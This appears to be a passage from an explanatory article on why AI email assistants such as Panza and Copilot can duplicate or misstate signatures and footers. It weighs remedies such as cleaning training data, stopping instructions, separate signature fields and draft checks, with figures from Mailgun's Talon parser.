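Panza's drafts matched the wording of real emails about as well after training on 75 to 100 emails as after training on the full collection. A few weeks of mail with an old phone number could therefore be enough to teach the model that number. BLEU, the score used to measure the match, counts short runs of words that the draft shares with the real email, so a model that reproduced a signature would score higher than one that left it to Gmail.

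Sign-offs could also depend on which model wrote Panza's training instructions from old emails, because the models included different details. For the same email from David, Llama's instruction covered only the proposal and a meeting, Mistral's included a request for "a polite closing", and Phi-3's included signing off with a name. An assistant trained on instructions like Llama's would learn to sign off without being asked, while one trained on instructions like Phi-3's might learn to do so only when asked.

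Panza receives some facts separately from the emails, in a short introduction to each request. The introduction gives the user's name and can include a job, an address and the names of the user's children. The user can therefore correct an old job title without retraining the model, although the model might still write the title it learned in training.

Panza can also look up similar old emails and add them to the request. Nicolicioiu's team suspected that the model sometimes reused too much of these emails and included too little of the new content. Training the model with both relevant and irrelevant retrieved emails helped it ignore the irrelevant ones. Signatures might be harder to ignore, since the one in an old email is usually still correct.

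In the Panza team's Chrome extension, Panza's draft replaces the request that the user typed in Gmail's message window. If Panza has learned the user's whole signature and Gmail also adds it, the recipient gets it twice.

### Four remedies and what they cost

Product makers can remove appended text from the emails they use for training or personalisation, tell the model to stop after the sign-off, keep the signature in a separate field, or check the draft before it goes out. Applied to the three faults in Anna's email, the remedies would do the following:

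| Remedy | Extra signature from the model | Old job title in Outlook | Extra signature from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove appended text from the data | Less likely | No effect | No effect |
| Tell the model to stop | Usually prevented | No effect | No effect |
| Keep the signature in a separate field | Possible unless the model is also told to stop | Corrected if the field uses the company directory | No effect |
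| Check the draft | Caught if the checker notices | Caught if the checker has the new title | Missed |

Appended text is hard to remove from the data accurately. The email company Mailgun released Talon, a tool that uses machine learning to find signatures. Mailgun's *Open sourcing our email signature parsing library* explains that a simple rule, such as deleting everything after a row of dashes, could delete the most important part of a message. In Mailgun's test, Talon found 954 of 1,030 signature lines but mistook 147 of 1,882 other lines for signatures.

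Those error rates would matter more in ordinary mail, because over a third of the lines in Mailgun's test were signatures. If only 100 lines in every 1,000 were signatures and Talon made errors at the same rates, it would remove about 93 signature lines and 70 others, so more than two fifths of the lines it deleted would be ordinary text.

The tools can also remove the sign-off. The tests for *langmail 0.9.0* treat the German closing "Mit freundlichen Grüßen", followed by a name, as the start of a signature. That may be fine for a help desk, where staff only need to read the customer's question, but an assistant meant to write like its user would lose some of the best evidence of how the user ends an email.

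Telling the model where to stop takes less work, because it needs no new data or training. But the right stopping point depends on what the mail program adds. If Anna's stored signature begins with "Regards", a draft that ends with "Regards, Anna" repeats it. If the signature begins with her full name and the model writes no sign-off, the email goes straight from its last sentence to her name and job title, with no closing phrase. The instruction also has to change if she moves to an account with no signature, and the model may not follow it every time.

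Storing the signature in a separate field best protects its exact wording. The model writes only the body, and the product then adds the stored signature, which the model can't alter. The drawback is that someone has to connect the field to each mail account, keep its contents up to date and make images work. The model may also lack information it needs. If the signature isn't in its input, it may write "call me on [phone number]" above a signature that contains the number.

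Checking can catch mistakes from any source if they are already in the draft. Text that the server adds would have to be checked on the server. A program can search the draft for square brackets and compare the last lines with the stored signature, and Anna can notice that her job title is out of date. But a careful human check uses up some of the time the assistant saved, and people may stop reading the ends of emails if those are nearly always right.

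It makes sense to combine a separate field for the signature, an instruction to leave it out of the draft, and a simple search for duplicates. Removing appended text from the training data matters most for an assistant like Panza, where the signature would otherwise appear in nearly every example.

### When someone wants the footer

Some users want the model to write this text. Bianca Bosker might ask her laptop's assistant to end every email with "Sent from my iPhone", and a solicitor might want a notice on one sensitive letter. A product that deletes all such lines would frustrate both. Bosker could put the line in her stored signature or her standing instructions, where it is clearly her choice. An assistant trained on her sent mail could also learn the line, unless a tool such as Talon had removed it first. Mailgun had to keep adjusting Talon for new phone signatures.

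Employers have a stronger reason not to let the model write the appended text. If a lawyer has approved a notice, the firm will want that exact text on the email, which a server can copy verbatim but a model may paraphrase. If the server prevents duplicates with an exception that looks for a sentence from the official notice, the exception won't match the paraphrase, and the email will go out with two slightly different notices.

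Copilot's controls are probably the wrong place to require a notice. According to CIAOPS, an organisation's policies always apply for compliance and safety, such as by blocking sensitive information, but they do not affect writing style. Putting the notice in each employee's Draft Instructions would also be unreliable, because a prompt can override them.

A server rule that adds the notice to every message is reliable but indiscriminate. A firm could instead let the model suggest whether an email is confidential and have the server add the approved text. Copilot already provides a similar judgement separately from the wording. According to Microsoft's instructions, a draft's sensitivity level may rise if the generated text has a higher level. A firm could presumably have its server add the notice only above a certain level. A wrong label could then leave a client's secrets without a notice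 or add one to an email that doesn't need it.
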